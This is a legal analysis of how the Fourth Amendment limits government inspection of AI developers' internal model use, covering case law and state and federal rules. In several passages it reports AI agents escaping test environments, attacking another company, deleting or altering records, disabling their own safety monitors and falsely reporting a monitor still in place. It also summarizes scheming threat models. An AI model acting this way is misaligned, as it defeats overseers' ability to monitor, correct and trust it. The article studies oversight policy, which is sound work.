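# Constitutional limits on inspecting AI labs' internal model use

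## Internal model use and the law of searches

AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. The US Constitution limits how far the government may inspect that use, mainly through the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by federal and state officials. The Amendment mostly determines whether a regulator needs a judge's approval to inspect a business, and what the business may do before it has to comply. It rarely forbids an inspection altogether.

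### Internal use and its records

Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside the company, for instance to write code or run research, before or without public release. Inspection proposals aim at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes identify these companies by the computing power used in training or by revenue. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Internal use has grown since. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code.

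Definitions of internal model use differ on borderline cases. Stix and colleagues count only systems available "exclusively for the developing organization." Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count any model that does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. A drafter has to choose between these definitions. Under the narrower one, the law would stop covering a model on the day of its release, even though the lab may still use it to write the code that trains its successor.

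All this work leaves records. Usage logs store what someone asked a model, what it answered and what actions it took. Permission settings determine which systems the model can read, change or run. Compute records show how much processing power each job used, and safety evaluations contain the results of tests for dangerous abilities or for misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what people intend. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose, among other things, the share of computing that goes to internal models, how long those models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They would limit most public disclosure to summaries and send the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted third parties, because it can expose research strategy and proprietary workflows. The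 level of detail also matters for constitutional law, because a live copy of every prompt an engineer typed is far more intrusive than a short summary, and a court would be unlikely to treat them alike.

### Why regulators want to look

Regulators can learn about a released model from users, journalists, rivals and independent researchers, but they have no such sources for internal use. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, since oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. California and New York require summaries of the risks of internal use, but not the underlying evaluation data. The internal model may also be riskier than the released one, because developers often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and can give a model permissions that no customer's copy has, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to start training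 runs.

Stix and colleagues based their case for risk on two scenarios. In one, a developer unknowingly hands its research to a model that is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such a model could gather computing resources and shape the next generation of models before anyone noticed. In the other, AI that speeds up AI research gives one company a large, undetected lead and enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. They also argued that companies have weak incentives to add safeguards to internal models, because safeguards often make a model less capable and there are no outside customers to reassure. Much of this was conjecture in April 2025, and they acknowledged that there was no public evidence about what permissions internal models had.

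In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their test environments and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents*, OpenAI's later report on the breach found that agents had also hacked parts of the company's internal systems, and that some models had tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions. This matters for an inspection law because a misbehaving model may have edited the logs an inspector would ask for.

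OpenAI let outsiders examine the breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI could redact their text, but they state that, apart from cuts they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. According to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*, the company acknowledged in September that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, but only after Reuters reported that a swarm of them took over a German wiki. On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for such disclosures, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports.

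The clearest case of trouble in ordinary internal work came a month later, on October 20, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its safety monitoring during coding jobs. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 3 an agent running on the GPT-6.1 Sol model switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. The agent had been told earlier not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated that instruction as a reason to disable the alerts. Three days later OpenAI discovered that a second agent, while migrating a program, had removed the program's monitor to match a reference version and then falsely told the user that the monitor was still in place. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company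 had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but said that it had no "satisfying explanation."

These incidents confirm part of what Stix and colleagues feared. Agents acted against the company's wishes, and in October they did so by weakening the controls that were supposed to catch them. This still falls short of a model with long-range plans of its own, and nothing in the incidents bears on the scenario about concentrated power. They do show how much the public's knowledge depends on the developer. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, drew that conclusion at an August event, saying that voluntary reports had proven insufficient and that the country needed mandatory incident reporting, a power to investigate and more visibility into internal deployments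 (LawAI, 2026). President Trump has instead urged the industry to police itself.

### What the Fourth Amendment restricts

The Fourth Amendment protects people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects, against unreasonable searches and seizures," and provides that "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause." Nearly every term in these clauses needs explaining.

Under the Fourth Amendment, a search is a government intrusion on property or on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If a measure is neither, the Amendment's limits on searches do not apply to it. A measure can also be one kind of intrusion without being the other. Maine requires lobstermen to carry GPS trackers on their boats, and in *Thompson v. Wilson*, a brief supporting a challenge to that rule, Milito, Smith and colleagues (2026) raise the question of whether courts must consider the trespass on the boat as well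 as the owner's expectation of privacy. A state that installed its own monitoring software on a developer's servers would raise the same question. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection in information they give to others. Courts have narrowed the doctrine, but it could matter where a developer's usage logs are stored on another company's machines.

A warrant is a judge's advance permission to search a particular place for particular things. To get one, officials must show probable cause, which in a criminal investigation means good reason to believe that the evidence is in that place. The overall standard is reasonableness. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the leading case on regulatory inspection, the U.S. Supreme Court saw no ready test for reasonableness other than weighing "the need to search against the invasion which the search entails." In practice,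 courts often rely on a default rule that a search of private property without consent or a warrant is unreasonable unless it falls within one of a few defined exceptions.

### How inspections came under the Amendment

For a long time, that default rule largely did not apply to regulators. Some early decisions applied the Amendment only to searches for evidence of crime, according to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*. In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the conviction of a homeowner who had turned away a health inspector who had no warrant. The majority held that such inspections touched at most the "periphery" of what the Constitution protects, because the inspector only wanted to compare physical conditions with a local code. It also doubted that warrants would help, because a city chooses which areas to inspect on broad grounds,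 such as the age of the buildings, and a judge who did not review that choice would be a rubber stamp.

*Camara* overturned this eight years later. In November 1963 a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that a tenant was living on the ground floor, which the building's permit did not allow. Inspectors tried three times to enter, but the tenant refused each time because they had no warrant, and the city arrested and charged him. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the tenant, six to three. Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, found it odd that the Amendment should fully protect people only when the police suspect them of a crime. Besides, a housing inspection could itself lead to criminal charges, since refusing the inspector was an offense. White was most troubled that occupants had to risk a conviction to find out whether the code really called for an inspection,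 how far it could lawfully go, and whether the inspector had proper authority.

San Francisco had also argued that public health depended on these inspections. White replied that nobody was proposing to end them. The issue was whether they could proceed without a warrant, which depended partly on whether the burden of getting one would frustrate the purpose of the search. The Court then eased that burden by letting judges approve routine inspections based on the condition of a whole area, without evidence about any one building. A housing inspector can usually come back the next day and find the same wiring. It is much less clear that an agency can safely wait a day for logs that a model or an employee might alter, and anyone defending surprise inspections of AI developers would emphasize this difference.

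On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to businesses in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). A warehouse owner had received a suspended $100 fine for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a city-wide canvass. The Court reversed his conviction, holding that a businessman, like the occupant of a home, has a right to be free from unreasonable official entries. Corporations also have this right. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a company successfully challenged a federal workplace-safety statute that let inspectors into its work areas without a warrant, and the Court confirmed that the rule against warrantless searches covers commercial premises as well as homes. Businesses have less protection than homes, however. *See* left room to inspect business premises in many more situations than private houses, and it did not question licensing programs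 that require an inspection before a company starts operating or markets a product. An AI licensing law might try to rely on this, although a model used only internally is never marketed.

Justice Tom Clark, who dissented in both cases with two colleagues, thought the new warrants were a sham and would wreck city inspection programs. He cited Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary and occupants had refused entry in 2,540 of 16,171 calls, roughly one in six. His practical worry hardly applies to AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and a judge could hear every application. His objection that a warrant on relaxed terms protects nobody is harder to dismiss, because a judge with no technical training may struggle to tell a sensible request for model logs from an excessive one.

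Lawyers now call this kind of inspection an administrative search, which officials conduct to enforce a regulatory scheme rather than to gather evidence of crime.

### Three routes for a drafter

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a government inspection of internal model use, and there is little scholarship on the question. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) seems to be the nearest article. It analyzes the litigation risks of licensing AI models, but it covers the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. Any forecast about AI developers therefore relies on analogy to cases about inspecting warehouses, hotels, mines and junkyards. Judges might not accept the analogy, since they could see a usage log as closer to a transcript of a company's thinking than to an ordinary business record.

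Drafters can borrow three methods from those older industries for getting information that a developer will not volunteer. A records demand burdens the company least. The agency sends an administrative subpoena, a written demand for records or testimony that a court can enforce, narrow or quash. The demand must be relevant, specific and narrow enough that compliance is not unreasonably burdensome, as *See* summarized. The company must also have the chance for pre-compliance review, in which a neutral decision maker considers the demand before the company can be penalized for refusing it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that lacked this protection. It let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, and hotel operators who refused faced up to six months in jail. The company needs only the opportunity for review, and most companies will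 simply comply. Officers who reasonably suspect tampering may seize the records while the review runs, as Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains. This power is useful where logs are easy to change. *Patel* was a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written rather than one use of it, as an as-applied challenge does. A developer could try the same against an inspection statute, without waiting to contest a particular inspection.

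The weakness of a subpoena is that the company searches its own records. To enter an office or examine a running system over the company's objection, an agency would ordinarily need an administrative warrant. A judge grants one based on neutral inspection criteria or specific evidence of a violation, without the probable cause that a criminal search requires. This easier standard depends on the purpose of the search. Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant for Worksite Immigration Enforcement* reports that in May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue such a warrant for a workplace immigration raid. An AI agency that was really building a criminal case could expect the same refusal.

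Inspection without a warrant or prior review gives officials the most power and is the hardest to defend. Officials can use it only in a closely regulated industry, one supervised so heavily that business owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. Even there, the inspection scheme must pass the three-part test of *New York v. Burger* (1987), which requires a substantial government interest, a need for warrantless inspection and an adequate substitute for a warrant. By the time of *Patel*, the Court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years, according to Justia: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, although they needed licenses and had a long history of public duties. Frontier AI development has no such history, and the Court has not so far recognized it as a closely regulated industry.

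## What American law already lets governments see

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that explicitly covers internal use. These laws require developers to describe their internal risks and report serious incidents, but none authorizes officials to enter a lab or read its usage logs. Congress has not passed a comparable law. Federal agencies rely on voluntary reviews, backed since June 2026 by the threat of export controls, and on a 1950 defense law that includes an inspection power.

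### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026 and was the main model for the other two laws. It applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties about internal use apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

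A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework," which explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that breaks its framework violates the statute, so its promises are enforceable, although it decides what to promise.

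The state also receives information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures, replaced them with confidential summaries for the state, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

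SB 53 gives the Office no power to obtain the assessment behind a summary, demand logs, question staff or visit a site. The Office's best source of leads may be employees, because the act protects those who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law gives its regulator more freedom to ask questions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's size thresholds but covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Developers must report a critical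 safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. They must also send quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and it must contain "all the information required by the office." The office can also write rules and consider new reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. A broad reading of these provisions would let New York ask for much more than a summary, but a court might hold that a registration form has to stay close to the identifying details the act lists. Either way, the provisions concern reports and publications.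 The developer must name a person to receive the office's inquiries, but the act does not expressly require anyone to answer them, and it gives the office no power to enter premises or read logs.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The act has the same thresholds and also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to publish a framework starts a year later. Large developers must register every year and send quarterly internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency. Incident reports go to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. From 2028, a private auditor must check each large developer's compliance annually, and the state receives the auditor's report with the developer's redactions. The act exempts from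 public-records requests any auditors' working papers that reach the state. Its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain some, but the act gives officials no power to demand them.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The text that the Illinois Senate passed sets the same amounts. These penalties, like California's, apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under these provisions for failing to do so. Attorneys general also commonly have subpoena powers under general state law, and all three acts preserve remedies under existing law.

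### Incidents and evidence

Incident reporting could tell a state when to look more closely, but the definition of an incident is narrow. The three laws list the same four kinds:

- tampering with or theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
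- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The Institute for Law & AI concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents triggered these duties. Only California's law was in force at the time. Nobody reported a death or injury, so the deception clause is the most likely to apply. Deleting records could satisfy part of it, but the agents had started in a test environment, and the clause also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The October case, in which an agent removed a program's monitor during ordinary coding and then denied it, fits the clause better. Even in that case, the developer first judges how much the risk rose, and the state may never hear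 of a case the developer considers minor.

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the laws also do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. All three require developers to retain for five years any information they redact from published documents, and Illinois adds a retention rule for audit reports, but none of these rules covers usage logs.

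A legislature could fill this gap without authorizing inspections. It could require developers to keep logs for a fixed period, in a form that their own agents cannot alter. It could also require them, after an incident, to preserve the relevant logs, permission settings and model versions until the agency decides whether to investigate. This would probably raise fewer Fourth Amendment problems than inspection, because developers can keep records without showing them to the government. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court did not question the hotels' duty to keep guest registers. New York's office might try to impose such a rule itself, but its power to add requirements refers to reporting and publication, not preserving evidence.

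### Voluntary review and export controls

The federal government sees models mostly because developers agree to show them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that every major American frontier lab takes part in voluntary evaluations by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, and developers sometimes supply versions with weaker safeguards so the center can probe for national security risks. These tests can show what a model can do, but not what the developer's staff and agents have been doing with it.

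President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model still under development, but the access period is counted back from a planned release date, which a model meant only for internal use does not have.

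The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Outsiders have had trouble judging these possible weaknesses. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers.

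Participation may be less voluntary than the order suggests. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer calls this the first use of such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate users by citizenship, so it disabled the affected models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30. It had imposed them even though Anthropic had already given the government a preview of the model and worked with it to reduce risks. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden controls makes it risky for developers to stay out of the review.

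Export controls restrict who may use a model, and an order against access by foreign nationals could even apply to a developer's own foreign employees. The controls do not themselves let officials inspect anything, but they give a company facing such an order a strong reason to open its systems. If the government later claimed that the company had consented to a search, a court would have to consider how free that choice was.

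### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the President could direct industry toward national defense. Section 705 lets the President require records and reports, inspect a company's books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The power extends only to what the President considers necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defense. Before an inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure no other agency already has adequate data.

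In October 2023, the Biden administration used the Act in Executive Order 14110 to require companies developing powerful models to report on their training plans and safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

A future president could revive the reporting program without a new statute. A survey of what frontier developers are building would fit the Act's purpose fairly well, but continuous reading of their logs to catch misbehaving models would be harder to justify. Although section 705 mentions premises, an agency using it against an unwilling developer should still expect to need a warrant. The statute in *Barlow's* also authorized entry, and inspectors still needed a warrant if the owner objected. The agency would also have to confirm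 that section 705 was in force, because Congress renews this part of the Act only for limited periods.

### What pending bills would add

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would give officials deeper access than any other federal proposal. As Kwon and Casper describe it, the bill would require developers to join a Department of Energy evaluation program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The evaluations would look for scheming and loss of control. A developer that did not comply would be barred from deploying its model, but the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. By Kwon and Casper's reading, the bill therefore has no way to enforce a request against a developer that keeps its model inside the company. A drafter could fix this by penalizing the refusal itself.

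Later proposals focus on transparency. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with rules on transparency, risk assessment and security testing. The law firm Pillsbury notes that it would also temporarily override certain state AI laws. This might suspend some of the reporting that states now receive. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the FRONTIER Act as still "a visibility bill at heart." The act combines published safety information, independent audits and incident reports with an emergency authority. Its override of state law is narrower, covering three specific functions.

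The FRONTIER Act also defines a large developer differently, as one that has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. The states' test, $500 million in revenue, could miss a company that spends heavily on models for its own use but sells little. The bill's test would cover more of these companies, although one with almost no sales would still not have the duties of a large developer.

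The Senate Commerce Committee planned to take up frontier AI legislation later in 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Three gaps, tested against the newer laws

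Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how the laws and bills of 2025 treat internal use. New York has since amended its law, and Illinois has passed one.

They call one gap scope ambiguity. California and New York tell developers to review their safety assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. Illinois copied the phrase without defining it. This matters less in practice because the quarterly summaries and incident reports apply to internal use of any extent. The more basic problem is that none of the three acts defines internal use itself, so a developer could argue that a model still in training or testing is not yet in use.

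They object to static compliance criteria because internal models change faster than reporting schedules allow for. They imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day through February. By March it may have quite different abilities, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The newer laws do little about this. New York and Illinois can refuse a developer's request for a different schedule, but they cannot use that provision to require reports more often than every three months, and an annual audit is even less frequent.

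The remaining gap is that regulators lack independent sources of information on internal use. Through registration, New York and Illinois learn which companies to watch, but not which models those companies run. Illinois has gone furthest toward closing the gap by requiring someone outside the company to examine its materials. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification in the California or New York laws and contrasted AI with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

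*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives a more favorable account of SB 53. It describes an approach of trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The statute clearly places that trust in companies, but it is harder to see how the government could verify their claims, since the Office of Emergency Services must work from summaries and has no stated power to inspect the underlying material. The report itself says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

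| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What officials receive about internal use | Power to demand more | Entry or log access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding, in force | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | None in the act | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration | Rules adding reporting duties | None |
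| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration; redacted audit reports | Redacted audit report on request | None for officials |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Access to covered models for up to 30 days before a planned release | None | Only by agreement |
| Export controls | Binding when imposed; lifted for Anthropic on June 30 | Nothing directly | Indirect pressure to cooperate | None from the controls themselves |
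| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Binding while Congress keeps it in force | Whatever the President requires for the Act's purposes | Reports, subpoenas and sworn testimony | Premises and records, probably with a warrant if the company objects |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Code, training data and model weights on request | Yes, but with no enforcement against purely internal use, by Kwon and Casper's reading | No entry power described |
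| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Transparency and incident reports; audits and registration for large developers | Emergency authority | No entry power described |

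## Which kinds of monitoring count as a search

A legislature can require monitoring without providing for a warrant or a judge's review if the monitoring involves no search or seizure by officials or people acting for them, although other parts of the Constitution may still apply. Monitoring that is a search can still be lawful if it is reasonable.

### The two tests

The Supreme Court uses two tests, and a measure that meets either one is a search. The trespass test comes from *United States v. Jones* (2012). Government agents had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's vehicle and monitored its movements. The Court held that this was a search because the government had physically occupied private property to obtain information.

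The privacy test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had recorded a man's telephone calls with a device on the outside of a public phone booth, and the Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth. Courts still use the test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion, which says that officials conduct a search when they intrude on something a person tries to keep private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

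An inspector who enters a developer's server room to gather information, or plugs a device into one of its machines, conducts a search under the trespass test. Software that officials install remotely is harder to classify as a trespass, because *Jones* left purely electronic signals to the *Katz* test. Using it would probably still count as a search under *Katz*, since developers keep their prompts, model outputs and permission settings behind passwords and confidentiality agreements, and *Barlow's* confirmed that a business has protection in areas it closes to the public.

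The Court in *Barlow's* also accepted that an inspector needs no warrant to observe what any member of the public can observe. An agency that opens an ordinary account and tests a released model is therefore not conducting a search, though such testing reveals little about internal use. The agency would be conducting a search if its staff bypassed access controls to reach a version the developer had kept private.

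A written demand for documents involves no entry, and Justice Samuel Alito has argued that an order to produce documents is never a search. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone location data, replied that the Court had already rejected this argument in 2018. A demand for a developer's raw logs is therefore a search if the developer can reasonably expect the logs to stay private. Such a demand is still much easier to justify than entry into a building, provided the developer has the chance for review that *Patel* requires.

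Asking for less data would not exempt an agency from the Fourth Amendment. The government argued in *Chatrie* that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that the Amendment applies regardless of the quality or quantity of the information, and noted that the police in *Katz* had obtained only 18 minutes of recordings. By the same reasoning, taking an hour of usage logs would be as much a search as taking a year of them, though the smaller demand would be easier to defend as reasonable.

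### A duty to keep logs

The closest recent case on log retention is about gun shops. Since January 2024, California has required licensed gun dealers to record their premises around the clock. Cameras must cover the entrances, the points of sale and the areas where guns are displayed, and indoor systems must record sound. Dealers must protect the recordings from tampering and keep them for at least a year. Officials need a search warrant or other court order to obtain recordings. An inspector already on the premises may check that the system complies with the law, but only if that access would not generally require a warrant.

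Dealers, gun-rights groups and private citizens sued. On August 27, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal of their case, *Richards v. Newsom*. Judge Lucy Koh wrote for the majority, and Judge Kenneth Lee dissented in part, disagreeing with her about inspections and free speech. But Lee did not defend the plaintiffs' main argument, that a search begins as soon as a camera starts recording, even if no official ever watches.

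Koh rejected that argument under both tests in *Richards v. Newsom* (LAW.co, 2026). In *Jones*, government agents attached the tracker themselves, whereas gun dealers install their own cameras, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any official had entered a shop. In the phone-data cases, the Supreme Court found a search when the government obtained the data, not when a phone company collected it.

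The plaintiffs also argued that the law turned dealers into agents of the state, which would make each dealer's recording a government search. Koh assumed, without deciding, that the usual tests for treating a private party as a state actor applied, and she found that the dealers met none of them. They described themselves as conscripts, so they were not willing partners of the state. Their businesses were not integrated with the state, financially or otherwise. Running a camera on one's own property is not traditionally a job for governments alone, and many gun shops had cameras before the law required them.

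This reasoning fits AI developers well, because they already keep logs to fix faults and investigate security problems. A law that set a minimum retention period would mostly extend that practice. A duty to create records that a company had no use for would be a little harder to defend, although nothing in *Richards* requires that the company already kept such records voluntarily.

The panel also rejected a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. The dealers own the equipment and choose how to install it, so the state does not occupy their property. The plaintiffs put the cost of compliance at about $17,000 but did not show how much it reduced the value of their property. The Ninth Circuit has held that even a 75 percent loss of value need not be a taking. Koh relied partly on the fact that gun shops are open to the public,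 which AI labs are not. Still, the state would not occupy a developer's property if the developer stored logs on its own machines. A state-owned monitoring device on those machines would be more vulnerable to a takings claim, because in *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) the Supreme Court found a taking when New York forced building owners to accept a cable company's equipment.

The plaintiffs' First Amendment claims also failed. The recording law does not regulate what anyone may say, make visitors identify themselves or force groups to disclose their members. The plaintiffs feared that the state would one day obtain and misuse the recordings, but Koh held that this fear was not enough without a concrete threat of harm.

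Lee thought the law went too far. He argued that constant audio recording would discourage customers from discussing politics and do almost nothing to catch thieves or illegal buyers. He also read the law as letting inspectors enter a home-based gun business without a warrant at any hour, go into a bedroom if the server was there, and watch hours of footage on the pretext of checking the equipment. In *Rush v. Obledo* (1985), the same court had struck down a law allowing unlimited inspections of home daycare centers, and Lee would have struck down this one too.

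The majority answered that the recording law does not authorize inspections. Other California statutes do, but the plaintiffs had not challenged them. Koh wrote that even if the law did authorize inspections, its limits on who could inspect, where and for what purpose would satisfy *Burger*. She added that the two home-based dealers could not sue over hypothetical future visits. The reasoning about *Burger* would help an AI regulator only if courts treated frontier AI development as a closely regulated industry, as they have long treated gun dealing.

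Lee's concern about footage also applies to AI logs. An official who checks whether a developer's logging system works could easily end up reading the logs. A drafter could reduce that risk by limiting the check to timestamps, storage records and failure alerts, and by requiring separate authority to read the logs themselves.

*Richards* does not decide whether officials need a warrant or court order to obtain the recordings, because California's law already requires one. Koh noted that a dealer could still challenge a specific search. In its defense, the state had relied on the law's limits on access, which California's attorney general, Bonta (2026), described as "careful and constitutionally adequate safeguards" in a July letter to the court, *Response to Notice of Supplemental Authority*. A state that copied the retention duty but let an agency read logs whenever it liked could not make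 the same argument. The decision binds only courts within the Ninth Circuit, but these include the federal courts in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters.

### Reports the developer must send

A reporting duty differs from a retention duty because it sends information to the government. The leading case is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), on a federal law that made banks report certain currency transactions over $10,000. Each report had to give the name, address and taxpayer number of the person making the transaction. The Supreme Court found the reporting requirement reasonable because the information was limited and clearly described, and because Congress had plausible grounds to think people misused such transactions. It also held that banks did not become government agents by keeping the records the law required.

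Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, limited the reach of *Shultz* by writing separately that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. The Court voted six to three, so there would have been no majority without them.

The Court also judged the Treasury's actual regulations rather than the broader wording of the statute. This could matter for the open-ended disclosure statement in New York's law. A court following *Shultz* would probably uphold a demand from the state's new office for modest details, even though the statute could cover much more, but the developer would have a far better case if the office used the same provision to ask for internal logs.

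The main current dispute over compulsory reports concerns the Corporate Transparency Act, a federal law aimed at anonymous shell companies. The Act requires companies to report the name, date of birth, address and an identifying number of each person who owns or controls them. In March 2025, Robert Jonker, a federal judge in Michigan, held that it violated the Fourth Amendment (Bloomberg Government, *Beneficial Ownership Reports Deemed Unreasonable Search by Judge*, 2025).

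The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Southeast, disagreed in December 2025. It held, in a challenge from Alabama, that the Act required no more detail than the reports in *Shultz*. All three judges agreed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup*. In April 2026, the challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

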